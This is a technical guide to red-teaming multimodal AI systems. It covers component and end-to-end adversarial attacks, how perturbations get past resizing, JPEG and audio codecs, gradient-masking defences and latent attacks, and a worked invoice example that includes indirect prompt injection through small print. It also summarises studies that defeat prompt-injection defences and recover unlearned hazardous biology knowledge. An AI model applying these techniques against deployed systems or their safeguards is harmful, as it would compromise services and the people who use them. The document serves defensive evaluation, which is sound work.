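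An evaluator can look for a weak stage by starting with an input that already makes the whole system fail and inspecting what each stage passed on. In a chain where one model transcribes a page and another answers from the transcript, a wrong total in the transcript points to the transcription. If the transcript is right, the failure began later. When an encoder passes vectors to a language model, the output is harder to judge because there is no single correct vector to compare it with. The encoder may have moved the vectors slightly and the language model may have been too sensitive to the change, in which case either stage could reasonably be repaired. The only convincing test is to harden one of them and attack the full system again. Owotogbe and colleagues similarly want auditors to check selected failures across data, models, software, infrastructure and the parts where people interact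 with the system.

### Systems that expose their representations

Direct representation attacks are realistic when vectors travel from the user's device to the cloud, as in *Vision Token Manipulation Attacks*, but the evaluator still has to establish who can alter them. Encryption with an integrity check stops a stranger on the network from changing the vectors unnoticed, but the device's owner can change them before they are encrypted. If the service has to resist its own users, the test should let the attacker send any vectors that the server accepts. The software on the device may also store its model's weights as 8-bit or 4-bit numbers to save memory, which is called quantisation. NIST notes that this can introduce weaknesses that the original model lacks, so the evaluator should attack the quantised version that users run.

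Stored embeddings are a second case. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the language model's context. The search often compares embeddings kept in a vector database, which NIST gives as an example of the resources such a system draws on. What the attacker can do depends on the kind of access:

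- Someone who can add a document to the collection controls its embedding only through the encoder, so every vector they produce is in the reachable set. The right test alters documents.
- Someone who can write to the database itself can store any vector at all. Here a direct representation attack matches the threat.

In a system that retrieves text, changing a stored vector affects which passage the search finds but doesn't change the passage's wording. The evaluator should record both whether the search returned the wrong passage and whether the final answer was wrong, since a language model may ignore an irrelevant passage.

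If an intruder has broken into the server, a robustness test covers only part of the problem. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to ordinary cybersecurity. A company whose database outsiders can change should fix that before it measures how many altered vectors the language model can tolerate.

### Are component tests worth running?

One practical argument for component tests is that they take less compute. If an encoder has 0.3 billion parameters, the language model has 13 billion and both process about the same number of tokens, an attack step through both takes more than forty times as much compute as a step through the encoder alone. Tests on a finished service may also be limited by the number of queries. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that attacks without gradients could need more than 100,000 queries per example. NIST's more recent figure is typically under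 1,000 for classifiers. For 500 examples, the first figure gives more than 50 million queries and the second under half a million, and even half a million may exceed what a company allows.

Component tests also save repeated work. The evaluator can build one set of altered images against a public encoder and submit it to every product that contains the encoder, without restarting the attack for each new question. However, the alterations may not survive another product's preprocessing or may have no effect on its language model. Reusing the images saves work when the evaluator is looking for failures, because each product's answers show whether it failed, but saves much less when the aim is to show that failures are absent.

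The complaint that component tests use unrealistic changes applies to direct attacks on representations that nobody can reach, but not to encoder-level attacks, which produce a file that anyone could upload. End-to-end attacks that use gradients can be unrealistic too. NIST recounts a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and hadn't used optimisation. The sample couldn't include attacks that fooled the detector completely, so it doesn't show that skilled attackers are rare, but it does suggest that a security test should include crude changes as well as optimised ones.

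The more serious objection is that component tests miss failures that arise between parts. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), which paired 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 testing firms, started from the same concern. Connecting a foundation model to existing data and software adds points of failure, yet much current testing covers only the model.

Safety engineers partly address this problem with an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence about parts to a claim about the whole. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) break a safety target for a robot into requirements for its learned components, using fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures of parts combine into a failure of the whole. They then estimate the probability that a classifier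 gets a random input wrong, based on its local robustness and how often each kind of input occurs in use.

The argument that independent components rarely fail together works for accidents but is hard to extend to attackers, who don't pick inputs at random. Suppose an assistant reads every invoice with two models and answers only if they agree. If each misreads 1% of ordinary invoices and their errors are independent, both misread the same invoice one time in 10,000. But an attacker who finds a single invoice that fools both in the same way can send it every day. Testing the models separately can't rule out such an invoice, and only an attack on the assembled system tests for it.

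It seems best, then, to use component tests to find failures with little effort and explain them, and to use attacks on the whole system to support claims that it resists outsiders. Singapore's voluntary guidance for testing applications built on language models also includes both kinds of test. For adversarial prompts, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* from IMDA, the government's media and communications agency, has tests of the application's output and a separate component test for input filters. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists adversarial prompts as one of four risks in the kit, along with hallucination, undesirable content and data disclosure.

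### A document assistant behind an API

A company sells an assistant that reads scanned invoices. Its customers upload the invoices they receive and ask for the total due. The assistant runs behind an API, an interface through which other software sends files and gets answers back. It contains a public image encoder and a private language model.

The customer has no reason to cheat, but a supplier who wants to be paid too much might. In NIST's terms, the supplier has resource control over the invoice. The supplier can also open an account and get query access, which allows rehearsal. The inventory looks like this:

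| Stage | Can the supplier alter it directly? | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice file | Yes | Not applicable |
| Decoding and resizing | No | No, but the supplier can guess common settings |
| Image encoder | No | Yes |
| Projector and language model | No | No |
| Customer's question | No | The usual wordings are easy to guess |

The company wants to claim that if a supplier changes a scan by no more than 8/255 per pixel value, the assistant still gives the right total on at least 99% of the invoices it reads correctly now. The supplier controls only the file, so the file is the intervention point. The harm is a wrong total, so the evaluator scores the final answer. Since the supplier can't choose the question, the evaluator has to test the same altered scan with all the usual wordings. The evaluator picks five and counts an invoice as a failure if any of them produces a wrong total.

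A pixel budget doesn't cover the easiest attack, adding a line of small print that tells the assistant to report a different amount. This is an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material that the system reads on someone else's behalf. NIST explains that it can work because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. The company needs a second claim, with no pixel budget, that covers added text as long as a person can still clearly read the printed total.

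Before any attack, the evaluator runs 500 randomly chosen invoices through the assistant, which answers all five wordings of the question correctly for 480 of them. If the assistant's wording or answers vary from run to run, the evaluator repeats the questions on the clean scans so that an ordinary error isn't mistaken for a successful attack. The evaluator then runs the attacks in order, from those that take the least effort to those that take the most.

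| Order | Test | If totals come out wrong, the evaluator may say | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crude changes (blur, crop, rotation) and added instructions | A supplier without technical skill can cause wrong totals | These particular changes had no effect |
| 2 | Encoder-level attack on the public encoder, with the altered scans sent through the API | A supplier can cause wrong totals with public weights and an ordinary upload | This attack failed, and others may work |
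| 3 | End-to-end attack on an open model with the same encoder, then a search by queries to the API | A supplier can cause wrong totals without seeing the private weights | A supplier limited to these methods and this many queries did not succeed |
| 4 | End-to-end attack on the company's own copy of the system | Harmful scans exist within the budget, and someone who knows the private weights can find them | The strongest attack tried found no failures |
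| 5 | Tests of single stages, on the failing invoices only | Hardening the stage that went wrong is worth trying | The cause is still unknown |

Crude changes come first because they take almost no effort and real attackers use them. A rotated or cropped page usually exceeds the pixel budget, so those results don't refute the 99% claim and need a separate line in the report. In the third test, the gradients of the open model substitute for the hidden ones. Carlini and colleagues advise choosing a substitute model as similar to the target as possible, and the shared encoder is a good start.

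Suppose the encoder-level attack produces wrong totals on 24 of the 480 invoices, or 5%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate for this attack is roughly between 3% and 7%, well above the claimed maximum of 1%. The evaluator can therefore conclude that the claim is false without running the expensive tests. The company may still pay for those tests in order to learn how large the problem is.

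The company retrains the encoder and asks for another evaluation. This time the evaluator adapts every attack to the new version, and none of them, including the end-to-end attack with full access, succeeds on any of the 480 invoices. The success rate of these attacks on similar invoices is therefore below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. This supports the claim but doesn't prove it, because an attack that the evaluator didn't try might still succeed.

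Full access makes the result stronger because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows less, but not the reverse. An outside evaluator who has only the API can't run the fourth test. If all the other attacks fail, that evaluator can make a claim only about suppliers who don't have the private weights, and should add that a leak of the weights would make the finding out of date.

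A direct attack on the encoder's vectors is used only in the last test, to find the cause. The supplier can't write to the vectors, so the attack's success rate doesn't belong among the figures for the claim. It would belong there if the company moved the encoder into an app on the customer's phone and wanted protection against customers too.

### What to put in the report

Owotogbe and colleagues expect an audit report to cover the objective, the evidence, the system and data, the findings and their limits, the remaining risks and the conditions for repeating the work. Carlini and colleagues want a precise threat model, the accuracy without attack and the settings of every attack. For a multimodal system, an evaluator who follows both should state at least these facts:

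- the claim, the attacker it concerns and the result that would have refuted it;
- the version tested, with every stage, its preprocessing settings and numerical precision, and any stage left out, with the reason;
- what the attacker can alter, what the attacker knows and which weights were public on the date of the test;
- the intervention, objective and measurement points of each attack;
- the perturbation budget, its units and the stage it applies to;
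- the number of examples, how the evaluator chose them and the questions asked about each;
- the accuracy before the attack, the definition of success and the person or model that judged it;
- each attack's steps, step size, random starts and number of queries, with evidence that the attack works on an undefended version;
- the evaluator's own access, and the tests that it ruled out;
- the results as counts as well as percentages and, for a direct representation attack, whether any allowed input reproduced the failure;
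- the changes that would call for a new test, such as a different encoder, new resizing software or the publication of private weights.

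## Reproducing resizing, compression and other preprocessing in the test

The supplier in the invoice example can send any file, but the company's software decodes, resizes and normalises it before passing it to the encoder. These steps can remove a perturbation that would have fooled the model, but an attacker who plans for them can often find another that survives. The evaluator therefore has to include the preprocessing both when searching for the perturbation and when scoring the finished file.

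### Rounding and normalising

Most image files store colours as 8-bit whole numbers, but PGD works with fractions, so saving its result shifts each value by up to half a step. This shift is at most a sixteenth of a budget of 8/255 and rarely matters, but it can be half of a budget of 1/255, where the only changes a file can hold are −1, 0 and +1. Some code cuts off the decimals instead of rounding. A change of +7.9 then becomes +7 and a change of −7.1 becomes −8, so the whole image gets slightly darker.

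Normalisation only shifts and rescales the colour values, so it removes nothing from the image. But it changes the units of the perturbation budget, which causes mistakes.

### What resizing does to a perturbation

Suppose a photograph measures 1,344 by 1,344 pixels and the model takes images of 336 by 336, a fourfold reduction per side. Each output pixel then replaces a block of 16 pixels. One simple resizer averages the block, and another, nearest-pixel sampling, copies only one of the 16 pixels. The table gives the effect of four changes to a block, in steps on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values.

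| Change to the 4 by 4 block | After averaging | After nearest-pixel sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise of typical size s on every pixel | Noise of size s/4 | Noise of size s |
| +8 on all 16 pixels | +8 | +8 |
| +160 on the sampled pixel only | +10 | +160 |
| +8 on eight pixels, −8 on the other eight | 0 | +8 or −8 |

The first result follows because the average of 16 independent errors has a typical size of s/√16. An attack that ignores resizing often produces changes that vary from pixel to pixel much as noise does, so averaging can remove most of its strength. If the attack instead computes gradients through the averaging step, all 16 pixels receive the same gradient, so PGD moves them in the same direction and the block shifts by the full 8. The two attacks have the same budget but could give very different success rates on the same model.

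Resizing can amplify a perturbation as well as weaken it. Many vision-language models use bicubic resizing, which computes each output value as a weighted average of nearby pixels, with some slightly negative weights. An attacker can increase an output value by raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative ones. For a fourfold reduction with the usual filter, the absolute values of the weights add up to about 1.37, so changing each of these pixels in the photograph by 8 steps can move the output value by about 11.

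Enlarging a small picture also restricts the attacker. A 168×168-pixel picture has only a quarter as many colour values as its 336×336 enlargement, so most altered versions of the large picture cannot be produced by enlarging a small one.

### Image-scaling attacks and exact collisions

In an image-scaling attack, the attacker alters mainly the pixels that the resizer reads. If the resizer shrinks each side fourfold by nearest-pixel sampling, it reads one pixel in 16. A person still sees roughly the original at full size, perhaps with some speckle, while the model receives a different picture. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to resizers that skip pixels or give a few of them nearly all the weight. Averaging over each 4×4 block is a good defence, since adding 160 to one pixel raises the block's average by only 10.

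The pixels this attack alters change by far more than 8/255, so an evaluator who tests only within that limit will never run it. The evaluator needs a separate test, either limiting the share of altered pixels or asking people whether the full-size picture still looks the same.

The last row of the table leads to the opposite problem. A pattern that adds as much as it subtracts within each block is visible in the photograph but disappears completely when the block is averaged. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) uses such patterns to build pairs of images that have different correct answers but reach the model as bit-for-bit identical data. In one pair, the first image contains three marks and the second contains two. A system that gives both images the same answer must be wrong about one of them, and improving the encoder or the language model cannot fix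 this.

The construction also works for bicubic resizing, because the software stores the filter's weights as whole numbers and some whole-number patterns cancel exactly. For a twofold reduction, the smallest such pattern adds 1, −3, 3 and −1 to four neighbouring pixel columns. Other filters are harder to exploit. With the Lanczos filter at the same ratio, some pixel would have to change by at least 63,150 steps, but an 8-bit file allows only 255. Cakiroglu and colleagues could build pairs for 17 of the 20 bicubic configurations they checked, and all 17 shrink the image by a whole-number factor.

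The experiments confirmed the calculation. All 10 pairs built for LLaVA-1.5 matched exactly, as did all 15 for Qwen2.5-VL, and none of 147 control attempts did. Computing patterns with fractional values and then rounding them to fit an image file produced no exact matches in 72 attempts, although only about 1% of the output values differed.

Such collisions are probably rare in ordinary use because few photographs have a suitable size, but an attacker can choose the size of the file. The researchers resized 200 benchmark images to a suitable size; 48 yielded a pair, and the added marks were clearly legible in only 8.

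### Cropping, tiling and attacks fitted to one pipeline

Cropping removes whatever lies outside the window and leaves the rest unchanged. An attack that includes the crop does not alter the margins, because the pixels there have no gradient. Models that handle large images often cut them into tiles and add a small overview, so each part of a perturbation reaches the encoder at two scales. In the tests by Cakiroglu and colleagues, VisualPRM, a model that scores reasoning steps, receives nine tiles at half size and an overview at one-sixth size. The number of tiles may depend on the image's shape, so the evaluator should keep the file's dimensions fixed throughout the test.

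Outsiders may be able to infer these settings even if the developer keeps them secret. In *Steal the Patch Size*, Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) inferred the input resolution and patch size of several hidden services using only their answers to synthetic images. They estimated that a small set of these queries costs roughly 10 to 50 dollars. Their method can't identify one fixed setting when a system crops according to content or resizes at random.

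Using what they had inferred, they then optimised perturbations within 8/255 on three open encoders and sent the perturbed images to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Each perturbation was meant to make the victim model name a chosen object. Both models are old now, but they suited the experiment because their preprocessing differs. GPT-4o resizes every image to one size, while Claude 3.7 doesn't.

| Attack | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude 3.7 |
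|---|---|---|
| Fitted to neither | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| Fitted to GPT-4o's preprocessing | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| Fitted to Claude 3.7's preprocessing | 62.5% | 18.5% |

Knowing the preprocessing raised the attacker's success rate by 8 percentage points on one model and 5 on the other. The rates on the unintended model are low partly because the fitted attacks also include a term that rewards failure under the other pipeline. Still, reusing images between products can mislead an evaluator. Someone who tried the images fitted to GPT-4o on Claude 3.7 would measure a 4.5% success rate and might think the model robust, though another attack with the same budget succeeds four times as often. It is safest to assume that the attacker knows the preprocessing, as one does with a public encoder.

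### JPEG compression

JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of broad and fine patterns. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed number, rounds the result and stores it. The divisors are larger for fine patterns, so small changes to fine detail usually round to zero while broad changes remain. Most encoders also store colour at lower resolution than brightness, which weakens changes that affect only colour.

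The rounding can occasionally amplify a change. With a divisor of 20, a pattern of strength 9 rounds to 0, but one of strength 11 rounds to 20, so an attacker who raises the strength from 9 to 11 changes the result by 20. An attack that accounts for the rounding can look for such cases.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, measured how much compression protects four open vision-language models. Their attack uses other models as stand-ins for the target and alters a photograph by up to 16/255 so that the target describes a different picture chosen in advance. Over 1,000 pairs of pictures, it succeeded 88.58% of the time on average without compression and 70.08% with it. The success rate of an earlier method, M-Attack, fell from 60.73% to 40.75%.

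The effect of compression varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Compression cut the newer attack's success on Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 86.0% to 58.5%, but on LLaVA-1.6-13B only from 88.6% to 81.2%. Wang and colleagues don't give the JPEG quality they used or say that either attack was adapted to compression. An attacker who optimised through JPEG would probably do better, so the success rates under compression are lower bounds.

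The order of compression and attack also matters. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) attacked an image classifier with FGSM, which is essentially PGD with a single large step. The attack reduced accuracy from 79.26% to 23.38%, and compressing the altered images raised it to 45.86%. When they compressed the images first and then attacked them, accuracy fell to 8.46%. They conclude that compression amplifies attacks.

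The paper's evidence for amplification is mixed. Its text gives 23.4% accuracy under plain FGSM, but its results table gives 10.03% for the same model and budget, which is close to the 8.46% for FGSM on compressed images. With PGD, attacking uncompressed images reduced accuracy more than attacking compressed ones on both convolutional networks listed for this dataset (to 0.01% rather than 4.73% on the smaller one), but less on a vision transformer. The two attacks also require different access. If the service compresses the images, changing them afterwards requires access inside the system, which someone who can only upload files doesn't have.

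Compression also causes errors without any attacker. In the same paper, JPEG compression alone lowered a larger classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 80.10% to 66.29%. An evaluator who measures accuracy on uncompressed images and attacks compressed ones will count those errors as successful attacks, so both measurements have to use the same preprocessing.

### Sound

A speech model that works at 16,000 samples per second can't represent frequencies above 8,000 Hz. Resampling a recording from 48,000 samples per second removes any perturbation above that limit and keeps what lies below. If the software skips the filter that should come first, high frequencies reappear as low ones, which allows an audio version of an image-scaling attack. A tone at 15,000 Hz, which many adults can't hear, becomes an audible one at 1,000 Hz.

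Lossy formats such as MP3 and AAC discard detail that listeners are unlikely to notice, and some developers have treated this as a defence. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) tests that idea with CodecAttack, which adjusts the vectors inside a neural codec (a learned compressor) rather than the waveform. The attack made audio language models give the attacker's chosen output in up to 100% of cases after MP3 compression and up to 84% after AAC-LC, although it had not trained on either format. Its changes lie mostly below 4,000 Hz, where codecs use most of their bits, while an ordinary waveform attack spreads into higher frequencies that codecs discard.

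Those are the best results rather than averages, but they refute the claim that compression reliably removes adversarial sound. An evaluator running such an attack should save the result as a sound file and report how much it differs from the original recording, because a limit on the codec's vectors doesn't measure how different the recording sounds.

Many speech models then convert the waveform to a spectrogram, a grid that holds the energy in each frequency band at each moment. This step merges neighbouring frequencies and discards phase, the position of each wave within its cycle. It usually also takes logarithms, which makes changes in quiet passages count for more. Raising a band's energy from 1 to 2 then has the same effect as raising it from 1,000 to 2,000. Gradients pass easily through a spectrogram, so the evaluator can attack the waveform directly. If the evaluator alters the spectrogram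 instead, there may be no recording that produces the altered grid, because its time windows overlap.

### Common errors

Researchers sometimes alter the data after preprocessing and describe the result as an attack on the input. There can be a good reason to work at that stage: in *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) altered images after preprocessing so that differences in preprocessing wouldn't confuse a comparison of several models. They fooled one model, ALIGN, in 99% of untargeted attempts by changing a patch of 16 pixels in its 289×289-pixel input.

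That is sound evidence about ALIGN, but a 12-megapixel phone photograph shrinks by a factor of about ten per side before it reaches that size, so reproducing the patch would take roughly 1,700 altered pixels. Someone who can choose the file's size could more easily upload a small image that doesn't need resizing, although some pipelines would still enlarge it to 256 pixels and then crop it to 224. The evaluator can find out whether the attack works by making the file and submitting it.

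Many tests never produce a file at all. The attack code hands its altered numbers straight to the model, so the test skips rounding, decoding and sometimes resizing. Attack code may also contain its own version of the resizer. Two functions that are both called "bicubic" can use different filters, and one may average over all the pixels it replaces while the other skips most of them. A simple check catches most of these errors:

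1. Save the altered image in a lossless format such as PNG.
2. Load it with the product's own preprocessing software.
3. Compare the result, value by value, with the numbers that the attack code gave the model.
4. Score the attack on the loaded version.

If the product accepts only JPEG, the evaluator has to save the image as JPEG and expect some difference in the third step.

Misread budgets are just as common. Eight steps on a file's scale of 0 to 255 correspond to different numbers elsewhere in the pipeline:

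| Scale of the colour values | Size of an 8-step change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 8 |
| 0 to 1 | 8/255, or about 0.031 |
| −1 to 1 | 16/255, or about 0.063 |
| 0 to 1, then divided by a standard deviation of 0.25 | 32/255, or about 0.125 |

A budget of 2/255 on a scale from −1 to 1 equals 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an evaluator sets a limit of 8/255 on data already divided by a standard deviation of 0.25, each pixel value in the image file can change by only two steps, and the evaluator will probably find the model more robust than it is. If the standard deviation differs between red, green and blue, the converted limit does too.

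A limit of 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1 is 7.65 steps of 1/255, so a saved file can change a pixel value by at most 7 steps, and rounding up to 8 would break the limit. Converting a limit on the number of pixels to a percentage also needs care. One pixel is about 0.1% of a 32 by 32 image (Botocan and colleagues give 10.24%) and 0.002% of a 224 by 224 image.

### Attacking through steps that block gradients

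Some preprocessing steps, such as rounding, give PGD no useful gradient. If a value rises from 120.3 to 120.4, it still rounds to 120, so the derivative of rounding is zero there. Backpropagation multiplies the whole gradient by that zero, so PGD stops changing the input.

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, gets round this by running the real step forwards and a smooth imitation backwards. Let p be the real preprocessing, z = p(x) its output and q a differentiable function that behaves much like p. The attack computes the loss from z but uses

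gradient for the pixels ≈ (∂q/∂x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂z.

For JPEG, the differentiable substitute q might be the same algorithm with a smooth curve in place of the rounding. The method also helps when the product's resizer runs outside the machine-learning framework. The attack can use the real resizer in the forward pass and the framework's nearest equivalent in the backward pass, and small differences between the two do little to weaken the attack.

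The simplest version, the straight-through estimator, takes q(x) = x, so the attack computes gradients as if the step weren't there. This suits rounding and mild compression, whose output is close to their input, and also works for tokenizers that replace vectors with codebook entries. It can't be used for resizing, which changes the input's size, but resizing is a weighted sum and already has an exact gradient.

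Random preprocessing needs a different remedy. If a system crops each image at a random position, a perturbation fitted to one crop may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) optimises the average loss over the possible transformations t:

maximise over δ: E[ L( f( t(x + δ) ) ) ]

At each step, the attack draws several random transformations, computes a gradient for each and changes the input in the direction of the average gradient. More draws give a steadier direction but take more computing time. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced the technique in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* and used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from most angles. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2025), in *MAA*, use a similar idea to make perturbations carry over to other models. They enlarge the altered image, slide a window across it and include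 every crop in the loss, so that the perturbation depends less on one model's patches.

Scoring a system that uses randomness requires random draws separate from those used in the search for the attack. The report should also specify how many attempts the attacker gets. If an altered image succeeds on 20% of draws and the attacker can submit it ten times, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is about 89%.

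CodecAttack averages over several bitrates and treats compression as a straight-through step when computing gradients. Combining these methods lets the attack work on compression formats that its search did not include.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

A defence can make PGD fail by making the gradient useless to the attack, even though images that fool the model still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that were accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and were said to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unstable. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

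Two of the broken defences consisted largely of preprocessing. One used steps such as JPEG compression and reduced colour depth, and the other randomly resized and padded each image. Attacks using BPDA and EOT reduced the accuracy of both to 0%. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples, was among the defences that did not mask gradients, and its measured robustness held under the paper's attacks.

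The paper also lists symptoms that an evaluator can look for in any test:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than PGD.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random changes within the budget cause failures that PGD misses.
- The success rate stays below 100% even when the budget has no limit.

Each of these signs means that the search is going wrong, since a white-box attack with many steps can do anything the weaker attacks do. But the absence of all four doesn't show that a defence is robust. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested thirteen newer defences, most of which had already faced attacks that their designers considered adaptive. All thirteen were much weaker than claimed. The successful attacks were often simple, but each had to suit the particular defence, so running BPDA and EOT routinely is not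 enough.

The pattern has continued with defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against harmful prompts and injected instructions, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. These defences handle text, so the result is only weak evidence about resizing or JPEG compression.

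Purification has attracted much recent interest for images. In this approach, a generative model cleans the input before the main model receives it. DiffPure, the best-known example, adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. This process is hard to attack through because it is random and takes many passes through a large network. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed better gradients and found DiffPure clearly less robust than its first evaluation had suggested.

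Wang and colleagues also tried DiffPure on the four vision-language models. It reduced their own attack's average success from 88.58% to 42.73%, and M-Attack's from 60.73% to 13.83%. These reductions are larger than JPEG's, but neither attack, as described, accounted for purification. An evaluator would need to test an attack designed to succeed with DiffPure in place before crediting DiffPure with the difference.

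## Perturbing internal representations directly

An evaluator who perturbs internal representations directly does not have to get past resizing or compression, and each search step only needs to run the stages after the perturbation. But the evaluator has to choose which layer to perturb and how large a perturbation to allow, and these choices can determine the result.

### Running the test

For LLaVA-1.5 and the photograph of the red bus, the test could go as follows.

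1. Run the unaltered photograph through the encoder and save its 576 vectors.
2. Measure the typical length of such vectors over a few hundred ordinary photographs, and set the budget as a share of it, such as 5%.
3. Run PGD on the saved vectors instead of the pixels, with a loss on the answer, and shrink any change that exceeds the budget.
4. Let the model write its answer from the changed vectors and score it.
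5. Score random changes of the same size for comparison.

If random changes cause almost as many errors as optimised ones, the budget is probably large enough to wipe out the picture's content, and the test reveals little about adversarial weakness. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) include random changes for a similar comparison in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They also clip every altered activation (a number that a layer outputs) to the range of the unaltered activations in the same batch, which makes the attack less likely to produce values that the later layers never normally receive. Clipping doesn't guarantee that any input could produce the altered activations, because a combination of values can be impossible even when each value is within its usual range.

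### Layer, norm and scale

If a developer multiplies an encoder's output vectors by 10 and divides the projector's first-layer weights by 10, the system gives exactly the same answers, but a perturbation budget of 1 now allows a relative change only a tenth as large. Scaling the budget to the typical size of the activations removes this problem.

Stating perturbation budgets as percentages doesn't make them comparable across layers. Later stages may amplify a 5% change at one layer, while a 5% change at another barely affects the output. An evaluator can better gauge each budget by measuring how far a fixed input attack moves the activations at that layer. If an attack within 8/255 moves one layer's activations by 20% and another's by 60%, a 5% budget is a quarter of the movement at the first layer and a twelfth at the second. Even budgets matched in this way permit different directions of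 change, so a higher failure rate at one layer doesn't prove that layer is weaker.

The choice of norm matters just as much. A limit of 0.1 on the change to each number allows a Euclidean change of 3.2 to a single vector of 1,024 numbers, but 76.8 to all 576 vectors together. A 5% budget can apply to each vector separately, which keeps every vector close to its original, or to all 576 together. In the second case, if the vectors have equal lengths, the attacker can use the whole budget on one vector and change it by 120% of its length, which is more than enough to erase it.

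Activations within one layer differ in their spread too, so Casper and colleagues tried a distance measure that adjusts for this, but found no clear difference in their results. Their method was sensitive to the choice of layer, and they admit that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. An evaluator should therefore test several layers and report the failure rate over a range of perturbation budgets.

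### Three attacks on fusion models

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, attacked the same task at different stages. Their models recognise actions in kitchen videos from picture frames, motion frames and sound. Each source has its own encoder, and a fusion network combines the three outputs. The attacker alters only one source.

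The end-to-end attack uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to change the source, with the loss computed on the final output. The transfer attack also changes the source, but optimises against a separate classifier that takes only that source as input, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the fusion network. The feature-level attack changes the encoder's output just before fusion. The table gives the percentage of verbs (such as "cut" and "wash") that each model recognised when the attacker altered the image frames or their features.

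| Fusion method | No attack | Transfer | End-to-end | Feature-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain joining of the features | 59.0 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Latent ensembling, trained on attacks | 61.2 | 54.5 | 22.3 | 9.4 |
| Gated fusion, trained on attacks | 60.9 | 56.9 | 26.0 | 18.8 |
| Odd-one-out fusion | 61.5 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 53.6 |

All three attacks show that the plain model is fragile, even when two of its sources are clean. Their results differ for the three hardened models. An evaluator who ran only the transfer attack would think these models were nearly immune. The feature-level attack does more damage than the end-to-end attack to two of them but less to the odd-one-out model, in which a small network estimates which source is inconsistent with the others and reduces its influence.

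These results don't establish that the odd-one-out model's remaining weakness lies in its encoders. The pixel budget was 8/256 and the feature budget was 3, but Yang and colleagues don't give the norm for the feature budget or the typical size of the features. The hardened models' accuracies without attack also differ between the two tests (for gated fusion, 57.1% in the feature-level test and 60.9% in the pixel-level test), which suggests that the tests used separately trained versions. The pixel attacks took only ten steps, so a longer search might lower the end-to-end figures.

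The study's motion and sound attacks alter intermediate representations, since software computes the motion frames from the video and the spectrogram from the recording. Someone who can alter only the video can't change its motion frames without also changing its picture frames.

If a model mixes its sources earlier, a feature-level attack cannot cleanly target just one of them, and the model may be more fragile. When Yang and colleagues attacked one of five frames in a different set of clips, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 22.5% with early fusion but only from 73.5% to 67.0% with late fusion. They suggest that early mixing lets the altered frame disturb the features of the unaltered frames.

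### Looking for failures that input searches miss

Evaluators also stress-test a model by perturbing its internal representations, hoping to find failures that a search over inputs would miss. This is most attractive for text, because a gradient search can move smoothly through the activations but not between prompts, which consist of separate tokens.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They took 65 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, here of hazardous biology. They tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks through the prompt and six that tampered with the model. Two of the six changed embeddings or deeper activations, and the other four changed weights. They scored the attacks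 by the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

Models that were vulnerable to changes in their activations tended to be vulnerable to adversarial prompts as well. Che and colleagues tested whether this held for an unfamiliar attack by adding one from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team could not see. The correlations with this attack were weaker, and the clearest were for removing some of the weights and for further training on harmless text. The evidence that direct representation attacks predict the success of unknown input attacks is therefore fairly weak.

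Fine-tuning, or further training, worked better as a cautious estimate. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as much as the institute's attack on 60. On the other five, a prompt recovered more than fine-tuning did, so a model that withstands tampering may still be vulnerable to a prompt. The 65 models are also far from independent, since all come from one base model and most are successive checkpoints of eight training methods. In another experiment, on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompts, but there were too few models to show a reliable correlation.

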